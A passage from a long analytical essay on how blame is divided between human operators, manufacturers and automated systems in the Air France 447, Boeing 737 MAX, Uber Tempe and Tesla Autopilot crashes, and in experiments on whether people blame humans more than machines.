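
Elish also counts the pilots of Flight 447 as a moral crumple zone. She argues, in part, that pilots of automated aircraft get little practice at flying by hand but must do it when something goes wrong. The BEA's findings support this. It found that training did not make up for the lack of manual flying at high altitude, and it criticised a design that left the crew to work out what the computers had already detected.

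Her claim that the operator had only limited control needs qualification. The pilots could move the aircraft as they wished, and lowering the nose in the first minute would probably have saved everyone. But they didn't understand the situation, and they had less than a minute to work it out before the stall. They still had much more control than the pharmacist, who could not have seen the patient's weight. Some blame for the crew therefore seems fair, but it does not reduce what Airbus and Air France should have done in the months before the flight, when they had time to think.

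The technology's reputation also suffered. Air France replaced the remaining probes within days, and the official report criticised the cockpit in detail. But Air France and Airbus kept blaming pilot error, and the courts took nearly seventeen years to reject that defence. Elish's idea describes the companies' defence better than the official investigation.

### How MCAS worked, and what Boeing told pilots

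Boeing had not told the pilots of the 737 MAX about the system that failed, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the MCAS software to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors.

MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the reading was too high, it turned the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds, which pushed the nose down. A pilot could interrupt it and move the tail back with the electric trim switches on the control column. But if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS moved the tail again. To keep it from restarting, a pilot had to flip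 two cut-out switches that disconnected the tail's electric motor. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly during normal flight.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA staff responsible for training did not know that Boeing had extended the software to lower speeds and made it more powerful. FLYING's *NTSB Questions Both FAA and Boeing Assumptions on 737 Max* explains that Boeing gave pilots no specific training on MCAS because it expected them to recognise a malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the tail moves by itself. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

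The safety assessment assumed that a crew would recognise the fault and respond in about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's tests for the assessment reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure behind it, which would also have set off a stall warning and false alerts about speed and altitude. Boeing classed the malfunction as "major" in normal flight, the same rating that Airbus had given to the loss of airspeed readings.

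### The two crashes and the argument over the pilots

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Its new angle-of-attack sensor was off by about 21 degrees. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The day before, a different crew had saved the same aircraft from the same fault by using the cut-out switches. That crew had an extra pilot in the cockpit who was free to watch. Their written report left out important details. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions, reliance on one sensor, information missing from the manual, a badly calibrated part and poor coordination in the cockpit.

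Boeing and the FAA first reminded pilots of the procedure for runaway trim, while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the unmodified fleet might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 in 100 crews responded correctly, but it let the aircraft keep flying. For a little over four months, this was a fairly direct test of whether instructions could substitute for a safer design.

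Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. Flight Safety Foundation's *‘A Gap’* reports that the two accidents killed all 346 people on board. The Ethiopian crew did use the cut-out switches, but they had left the engines at take-off power, and the plane was going too fast for them to turn the tail by hand. They switched the electric motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

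In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made seven recommendations to the FAA in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected when the aircraft was designed, and the NTSB said it was not analysing the pilots' actions. According to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty during 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), FAA guidance had let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' responses without clear directions on the effect of simultaneous alerts. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to test their assumptions more rigorously. Some newspapers also looked beyond the pilots, including the Philadelphia Inquirer, whose *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) described alarms that "shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit".

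Investigators later disagreed about the crew's role. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS and its false sensor readings. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The BEA, which also took part in the investigation, criticised the crew's failure to respond correctly just after take-off, before MCAS activated. None of these bodies was entirely detached. Ethiopia owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that had designed and certified the aircraft.

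The NTSB may well be right that a crew could have saved the aircraft. But a designer has to ask how often crews will do so, and the FAA's estimate had already allowed for some who would not. The Ethiopian pilots had more control over the outcome than the Lion Air pilots because they had at least heard about the fault, and it is reasonable to ask why they left the power so high. Boeing had far more control than either crew, since it could have used both sensors from the beginning.

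### Changes to the aircraft and to the training

The BEA records that after the Flight 447 crash, EASA banned the older type of probe from the A330 and A340 and allowed only one of the three probes on each aircraft to be the model that had been replacing it. EASA also proposed requiring new aircraft to cope with ice crystals. The BEA asked EASA to consider a dedicated warning for faults the computers had already identified, a visual stall signal and a direct display of the angle of attack. It also wanted a review of how the stall warning behaves at very low speeds.

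Boeing's changes to the MAX were more fundamental. Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree substantially. It acts only once for each genuine high reading, and it can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the control column. These changes greatly reduce the danger from a faulty sensor, even for a pilot who has never heard of MCAS.

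Training changed as well. In the summer of 2009, Air France gave its crews an extra simulator session on the loss of airspeed readings, which included high-altitude flight without the usual protections and the approach to a stall. It later changed its rules on which copilot takes over when the captain rests. For the MAX, the FAA required every pilot to complete new simulator training that covered MCAS. Boeing had sold the aircraft for years on the promise that pilots would not need simulator training, but had recommended it in January 2020.

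## The Uber test crash and Tesla Autopilot: who answered for the failure

Someone who supervises a partly automated car has much the same job as an airline pilot on autopilot, but with far less training and often only seconds to act. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Thirteen months later, a Tesla on Autopilot killed a pedestrian in Key Largo, Florida. In each case, the person in the driver's seat was looking down, though the company had told them to watch the road. Arizona prosecutors charged Uber's operator but not Uber. A Florida jury put two-thirds of the fault on the Tesla's driver, but ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

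### Six seconds in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was alone in it. Her job was to monitor the road and the system and take over in an emergency. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

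| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
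| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer around, and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
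| 0.02 | Disengages as Vasquez takes over | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg early enough. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have helped, because Uber had not programmed the software to predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk.

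Uber had also limited how the car could brake. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, roughly three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, the software did nothing for one second. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking after false alarms and give the operator time to take over, but the car gave no alert when that second began. After that second, the car braked firmly only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. Vasquez therefore got her first warning a fifth of a second before the crash.

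Vasquez could still have prevented the crash. The road was lit and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting. Vasquez had more control than the pharmacist with the missing weight, because the information she needed was in front of her.

### The safeguards that Uber removed

The NTSB found that Uber had made Vasquez's attention matter much more than it needed to. Before the crash, Uber had:

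- switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving
- cut the crew from two people to one in the autumn of 2017, which let it run more test cars
- installed cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings
- begun testing on public roads without a safety division or a dedicated safety manager.

Volvo's system might have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her path, assuming ideal sensors, and the standard car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber had switched the system off because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. But Uber solved both problems before it resumed testing nine months after the crash.

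Uber also knew that some operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them on video, retrained nine and fired nine. It usually looked at the recordings only after someone reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. A second operator would have been able to see phone use as well as help watch the road.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause nevertheless begins with Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It then lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight. The NTSB says it does not assign blame, but its statement, like the BEA's summary of the Air France 447 crash, makes it easy for readers to blame the person at the controls.

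### The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez

Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they asked neighbouring Yavapai County to decide on charges. In a short letter, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but did not explain why (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

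Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (Houck, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). According to the NTSB, her account streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the road where Herzberg later died.

Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), wrote in *Demand For Dismissal* that she was only listening to the show, which Uber allowed, on a personal phone on the passenger seat. They said she was looking at her work phone, near her right knee, because Uber required operators to monitor a stream of messages from headquarters. If so, Uber gave her a reason to look away from the road and deserves more of the blame. But Vasquez had told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, that the work phone was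 on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet had recorded no such activity.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, so no trial tested these accounts. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* quotes the prosecutor as saying that she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer answered that Uber had made a crash only a matter of time by putting her in the car without a second employee.

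Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, according to Fortune (2019). The crash also damaged the whole industry's reputation, so Vasquez did not protect the technology in the way Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would suggest. But only she faced a criminal charge. Blaming her was fair if she was watching television, and at least partly fair if she was reading messages, since she knew she might have to take over at any moment. The difference between her treatment and Uber's is much harder to justify. In France, the appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France because it looked further back than the pilots' last actions. Polk may have had good reasons for not doing the same with Uber, but her letter does not give them.

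### How Tesla told drivers about Autopilot's limits

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The manual warned drivers to use it only on divided highways without stop signs or cross traffic. Before using it for the first time, drivers had to accept an on-screen agreement to keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible for the car. If the car failed to detect their hands, it warned them, and after enough ignored warnings it disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

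This is close to a private AI literacy mandate, in which the company states the limits and the customer accepts them. It let Tesla argue after a crash that the driver knew Autopilot could not drive by itself, promised to watch the road and broke that promise, so the driver had caused the crash and the car was not defective. In a court filing about the Key Largo crash, in which McGee was the driver, Tesla (2025) used the headings "Tesla Provided Extensive Warnings" and "McGee Was the Sole Cause of Plaintiffs' Injuries".

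Tesla's advertising gave drivers a different impression, starting with the product's name. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which a Tesla appeared to drive itself. The video said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and it later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that Autopilot was safer than a human driver and that human intervention would soon make the car less safe. A driver who believed Musk would have taken the on-screen agreement for a legal formality.

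Tesla has also argued that nobody has shown that every buyer saw the statement about "self-driving" on its website. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that the company made this argument when it asked an appeals court to break up a class action over its "self-driving" promises. The argument is reasonable, since visiting a website is poor evidence that someone has read a particular claim. But clicking to accept the agreement, as drivers had to do before they could use Autopilot, is also poor evidence that they understood it.

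### What US regulators found

The NTSB had raised the problem before the Key Largo crash. It investigated the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla hit a truck in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and a 2018 crash in Culver City, California. It found that the probable cause of both crashes included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation. In the Williston case, it also criticised a design that let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. In 2017, it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention and prevent their systems from running on roads they were not designed for. By early 2020, all of them except Tesla had replied.

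Much of the criticism concerned how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. For years, its cars measured only whether there was a slight turning force on the steering wheel. A driver could apply that force while looking at a phone, and some owners used an orange or a water bottle to apply it for them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can require recalls, reached similar conclusions in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and identified 211 in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. It found that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for a product that allowed so much freedom, and that the name "Autopilot" might lead people to trust it too much. It also linked foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes.

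These findings support both sides. Tesla can fairly point out that an attentive driver would have had time to act in all 211 crashes. But when so many people make the same mistake with the same product, individual carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Reason's substitution test, which asks whether others would probably have done the same, also applies reasonably well here. It doesn't settle the matter, because most Autopilot users did not crash, and the 211 crashes don't show how many of those users were paying attention.

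In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and added stronger alerts and controls through a software update. Tesla had told NHTSA that it did not agree with the agency's analysis, but Straight Arrow's *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash* describes the recall as an admission that the earlier alerts and controls were too weak to prevent misuse. NHTSA later opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, partly because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse some of the changes.

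### The two sides in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from work with Autopilot on. He was on the phone, trying to book a flight, when he dropped it and bent down to pick it up. He had been pressing the accelerator, and the car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour, in a 45 mph area, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

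Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom allowed two main arguments about the design to go to trial. One was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it could not handle, such as this one. The other was that the car did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention.

McGee's record supported the argument about attention. Marquette Law School explains that a driver who ignored enough warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, but the judge left the question to the jury.

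Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash because he was speeding, looking for his phone, and pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. It said no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash. After the verdict, Tesla accused the plaintiffs of inventing a story that blamed the car when the driver had "from day one – admitted and accepted responsibility", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

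Tesla's argument about the accelerator is a strong explanation of why the car didn't brake. It is less convincing as a complete answer, because the plaintiffs also claimed that Autopilot had made McGee feel safe enough to look for the phone. He testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in its way. The main question is whether he would have bent down in a car that he had to steer himself. He might have, since people reach for phones in ordinary cars too, but a driver who is steering usually notices soon that he can't keep the car in its lane while looking for a phone.

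McGee's admission did not end the case either, because Tesla could also be at fault and he had no authority to accept responsibility on its behalf. Benavides and Angulo had not read a manual or accepted an agreement with Tesla. Marquette Law School suggests that this distinguished the case from an earlier trial, in which a jury had cleared Tesla after a crash involving a driver who had been drinking.

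The plaintiffs also had trouble obtaining evidence. Lincoln Daily News reports that Tesla repeatedly denied having key data from the crash, until a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs showed that the company had it all along. Tesla denies withholding data from crash victims' families. Drivers have a similar problem when a manufacturer blames them, because the manufacturer may hold the best record of what the car was doing.

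### How the jury's percentages became money

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Participants in experiments on such crashes also tend to put most of the fault on the human. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Florida law generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, and juries can assign a share to someone who is not a defendant. Tesla therefore owed 33 percent of those losses, or $42.57 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports the split as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo.

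McGee's 67 percent came to $86.43 million, but the verdict did not require him to pay it. He was no longer a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum (The Express Tribune, 2025). Unless that settlement was enormous, the victims will never receive most of the compensation the jury thought they deserved. Shifting fault from a company to an individual can therefore hurt the victims more than the individual. Under the EU's new product liability directive, by contrast, Tesla could not have reduced what it owed these victims by pointing to McGee's mistakes.

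Each percentage point of fault shifted from Tesla to McGee saved the company $1.29 million, so evidence that he understood Autopilot's limits, such as the agreement and the strikeouts, was valuable to Tesla even though it lost the case. Florida changed its law in 2023 so that, in most new cases, a claimant who is more than half at fault recovers nothing. Under that rule, an injured driver with McGee's share of the fault would usually receive no damages.

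The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Comparative fault did not reduce this amount, which was about 82 percent of the total. According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury had to consider what Tesla knew about the danger, how serious its misconduct was and how much money it had. To award punitive damages for gross negligence, the jury had to find that Tesla consciously disregarded people's safety or was indifferent to it. McGee's carelessness was not a defense to that finding, and evidence of earlier misuse could count against Tesla by showing that it knew what drivers were doing.

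Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. It asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing among other things that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury, according to Electrek (2026). Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports.

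The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports their argument that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. It also reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such driving systems stalled in committee in March.

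The damages depend on which of Tesla's arguments succeed. The table shows the amounts, in millions of dollars, if the limits Tesla requested in its August 2025 motion are applied to the jury's division of fault.

| Outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | 42.57 | 200.00 | 242.57 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's compensatory share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
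| Punitive damages capped at Tesla's compensatory share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| Same cap, and the victims' total losses reduced to $69 million | 22.77 | 22.77 | 45.54 |
| Tesla wins on liability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either cap applies, the driver's share of the fault reduces the punitive damages as well as the compensatory award. With a cap of three times the compensatory award, moving one percentage point of fault from Tesla to McGee would save the company $5.16 million instead of $1.29 million. Tesla would then have a stronger financial reason to emphasise what drivers had been told.

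### What better knowledge would have let them do

Better knowledge would probably not have helped Vasquez much. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations and included practice with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalking pedestrians. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash. She might have been more careful if she had understood that the car would suppress its brakes for a second without alerting her. But Uber had already told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which should have made it clear that they might have to brake themselves.

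The operator lacked a reason to keep watching the road. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at catching an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. Experience with a system that usually works can therefore undo the effect of a course about its limits. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. Both measures address lapses in attention as they happen. Uber also expanded its training, but that change was probably less important.

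McGee's case is less clear, because he seems not to have known that pressing the accelerator would stop Autopilot from braking. If he had known, he might have left the phone on the floor until he could pull over, and a short, specific lesson could have taught him this. More general warnings would probably have done little, since he had already had 23 strikeouts. But he didn't need to understand AI to see that searching the floor of a car at 62 miles per hour was dangerous, so the jury had good reason to give him most of the fault.

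Musk himself blamed complacency in 2018, saying, "It's not a lack of understanding of what Autopilot can do", according to The Daily Beast. He also said that drivers thought they knew more about Autopilot than they did, which sounds like a lack of understanding. But if complacency was the main problem, Tesla had little reason to expect more warnings to solve it. A longer lockout would have worked even on a driver who was tired of warnings, and so would software that blocked Autopilot on roads with stop signs.

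Better design also has limits. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a more recent crash in Texas, in which a Tesla went into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pushed the accelerator all the way down. A better attention monitor might not have helped, and a car that never lets its driver override it would be dangerous in other ways. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shields people from prosecution for how an approved car drives itself, but a driver who takes over becomes responsible again.

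## Experiments on whom people blame when a human and a machine both fail

To test whether people judge humans more harshly than machines, psychologists use vignettes, short invented stories that are identical except for one detail. They give different versions to different people and compare how much those people blame the human and the machine. Court cases can't settle the question because no two crashes are alike. Prosecutors may have charged Vasquez but not Uber because of a bias against the person at the wheel, or because of the television show on her phone.

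### Older research on blame

The fundamental attribution error, which Lee Ross named in 1977, is the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character and overlook their circumstances. Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967) showed American students essays for and against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew that an instructor had told the writer which side to take, they thought the writer probably believed it. Someone who reads about a driver looking away from the road might likewise think the driver careless, and overlook that anyone's attention drifts after hours of watching a nearly perfect system.

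Jones and Richard Nisbett also suggested that people cite circumstances more when explaining their own actions than when explaining other people's. Research on software agents, such as *Who Is to Blame?*, still cites this idea, but Bertram Malle's 2006 review of 173 studies found almost no such difference on average.

Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) described a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and listed four ways it could have ended. He told some participants that one of these had happened, then asked how likely each ending would have seemed beforehand. They gave a higher probability to whichever ending he had reported. People who judge an accident have the same problem, since they already know the machine was wrong.

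In his culpable control model (2000), Mark Alicke accepts that people blame someone more when that person seems to have had control over what happened. But he argues that observers who dislike someone's conduct overestimate that control, which justifies the blame they already feel. In one of his earlier experiments, participants read about a man who speeds home in the rain and crashes. Some read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and others that he was hurrying to hide cocaine. Those who read about the cocaine considered him more of a cause of the crash, although he had driven the same way in both versions.

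### Drivers and cars that make the same mistake

Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) applied this kind of experiment to automated cars. In their stories, a main driver controls the car and a backup driver can override the main driver. Each can be a human or a machine. In the version closest to Tesla's Autopilot, the machine drives and the human supervises. The main driver fails to avoid a pedestrian, the backup fails to step in, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame, and in some studies for causing the death. For the machine, they rated either the car or the company that made it.

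People blamed the human more in all five studies, but the size of the gap varied greatly:

| Study | Story | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short vignette | 786 Mechanical Turk workers | 16.9 |
| 2 | Short vignette | 382 Mechanical Turk workers | 17.5 |
| 3 | Vignette in which the car must hit one person or five | 389 Mechanical Turk workers | 3.6 |
| 4 | Imitation newspaper article | 375 people | 10.7 |
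| 5 | Imitation newspaper article | 2,000 people, representative of the US population | 2.6 |

In the first study, people also blamed the machine less when a human supervised it than when another machine did, which is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone. An earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues' *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), lists the average blame ratings. In the Autopilot-like car, the human scored 73 and the machine 57. When a second machine supervised instead of the human, the main machine scored about 68 for the same mistake, about 11 points more.

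Awad and Levine conclude that juries may be too lenient with carmakers, and that national safety rules may have to make up for it. The fifth study makes that conclusion seem too strong. Its participants resemble a jury much more closely than Mechanical Turk workers do, and for the Autopilot-like car they gave the human about 70 points and the machine about 66. A gap that small could decide a case where the law denies compensation to anyone more than half at fault, but it would rarely matter otherwise. The gap also fell from 10.7 points to 2.6 when the stories were the same, which is hard to explain, though the most obvious difference is who took part.

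### Drivers who had lost the ability to react

The human in those stories fails to act, but readers don't learn whether the human could realistically have acted in time. To look at this more closely, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read about a car that drives itself without trouble for a long time, then suddenly asks the driver to take over. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. In some versions, the driver had been watching the road. In others, the driver had lost concentration for seconds or minutes, either by choosing to do something else, such as look for a podcast, or by letting their mind wander.

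Participants rated distracted drivers' awareness about 31 points lower than attentive drivers' on a 100-point scale, and they thought less aware drivers were less able to take control. But their ratings of a driver's ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held that driver. They assigned the car about 65 points less responsibility than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They held distracted drivers 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and it made no significant difference whether the distraction was deliberate.

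Beckers and colleagues argue that responsibility should fall when ability falls, so they consider these ratings unreasonable. Their argument is too generous to some of the drivers. A driver who decides to read the news chooses to give up control and can fairly be blamed for that choice, even if they had no chance once the alarm sounded. Most people judge drunk drivers the same way. Blaming a driver whose mind wanders after a long, uneventful trip is harder to justify, because the automation makes this more likely and nobody decides to do it. The attentive driver has an even better excuse, yet people held that driver mainly responsible too.

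In their explanations, many participants wrote that the driver was supposed to supervise the car, had chosen to use it, or should have known from the manual what it required. This bears directly on AI literacy because participants treated knowledge of the system's limits as a reason for blame, much as Tesla did in court. But they may not have known much about supervising a car themselves. Of the 250 people recruited, 201 rarely or never drove a partly automated vehicle, and the researchers did not tell participants how badly people supervise such vehicles.

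People sometimes hold others responsible for harm they had no direct control over. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments in which 2,668 participants judged people riding in vehicles that injured a pedestrian. Participants held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than passengers in an ordinary taxi, although neither group had direct control of the vehicle. Owners might deserve some responsibility for buying the car or neglecting its maintenance, but participants also held passengers in driverless taxis more responsible, and those passengers had only ordered a ride.

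### Blame for developers and deployers

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 participants in total. The "users" they asked about were organisations that had adopted an AI system, which the AI Act calls deployers. In the first study, a company's software rejects a job applicant. In the other two, a hospital's software decides that a patient with serious symptoms can wait. The software gives no reason, an ordinary reason or a discriminatory one, such as the patient's sex. In the hospital stories, the patient either receives medication after a long wait or dies.

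Participants blamed both the developer and the deployer heavily. An ordinary explanation from the software did not change how much they blamed either one, which does not support the hope that explainable AI will make it clearer which humans are responsible. A discriminatory explanation increased blame mostly for the developer. The effect was large in the hiring study (a partial eta squared of 0.17, meaning that the explanation accounted for 17 percent of the variation in blame that other factors did not explain) and medium in the hospital studies (0.06 and 0.07).

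The patient's death had its largest effect on blame for the hospital (partial eta squared of 0.07 in one study and 0.08 in the other), even though the hospital had used the same software in the same way whether or not the patient died. Some increase makes sense because a death is worse to be responsible for, but knowing the outcome probably also made the hospital's choice of software look worse.

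These results are evidence against the idea that people always overlook the organisations behind an AI system. But the stories included no nurse or doctor who approved the software's decision, so the results do not show whether such a person would have drawn blame away from the hospital and the developer. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* suggests that this might happen. Its participants held a supervisor more responsible when the AI worked under supervision, and the other people and companies connected with the AI more responsible when it worked alone.

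### When people blame the machine at least as much

Awad and Levine found one situation in which people strongly blamed the machine. When a human was driving correctly and the machine swerved into a pedestrian, the machine's blame score was 84 and the human's was 19. A human who wrongly overrode a machine got about as much blame as the machine did, so people were responding to the mistake rather than to who made it. The 737 MAX crashes were partly like the first case, which may help explain why so much of the public criticism went to Boeing.

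Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* describes three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, blaming the human more meant blaming the machine less, and vice versa. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha's *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports two experiments with 200 people each. Participants blamed AI systems and humans about equally for bail decisions, although they expected humans to take more responsibility for doing the job properly.

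Other research suggests that people judge machines more harshly than humans. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites a study in which people judged a crash more severely when automation, rather than a human, had caused it. They blamed the automation and its designers more than they blamed humans for an equally serious crash, and thought the victims deserved more compensation.

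These findings can be reconciled. People seem willing to blame a machine or its maker when the machine alone did something wrong, but more lenient toward them when a human could have corrected the mistake, even if that would have been difficult. A rule that puts a human in charge of checking an AI system creates the second situation.

### Mock jurors and radiologists

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits, as described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one lawsuit, a radiologist misses bleeding in a patient's brain. Some jurors read nothing about AI, some read that an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and others read that the AI had found it.

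| What jurors read about the AI | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Over 56 percent |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50 percent |
| The AI also missed the bleeding, and how often it wrongly clears a scan | About 33 percent |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75 percent |

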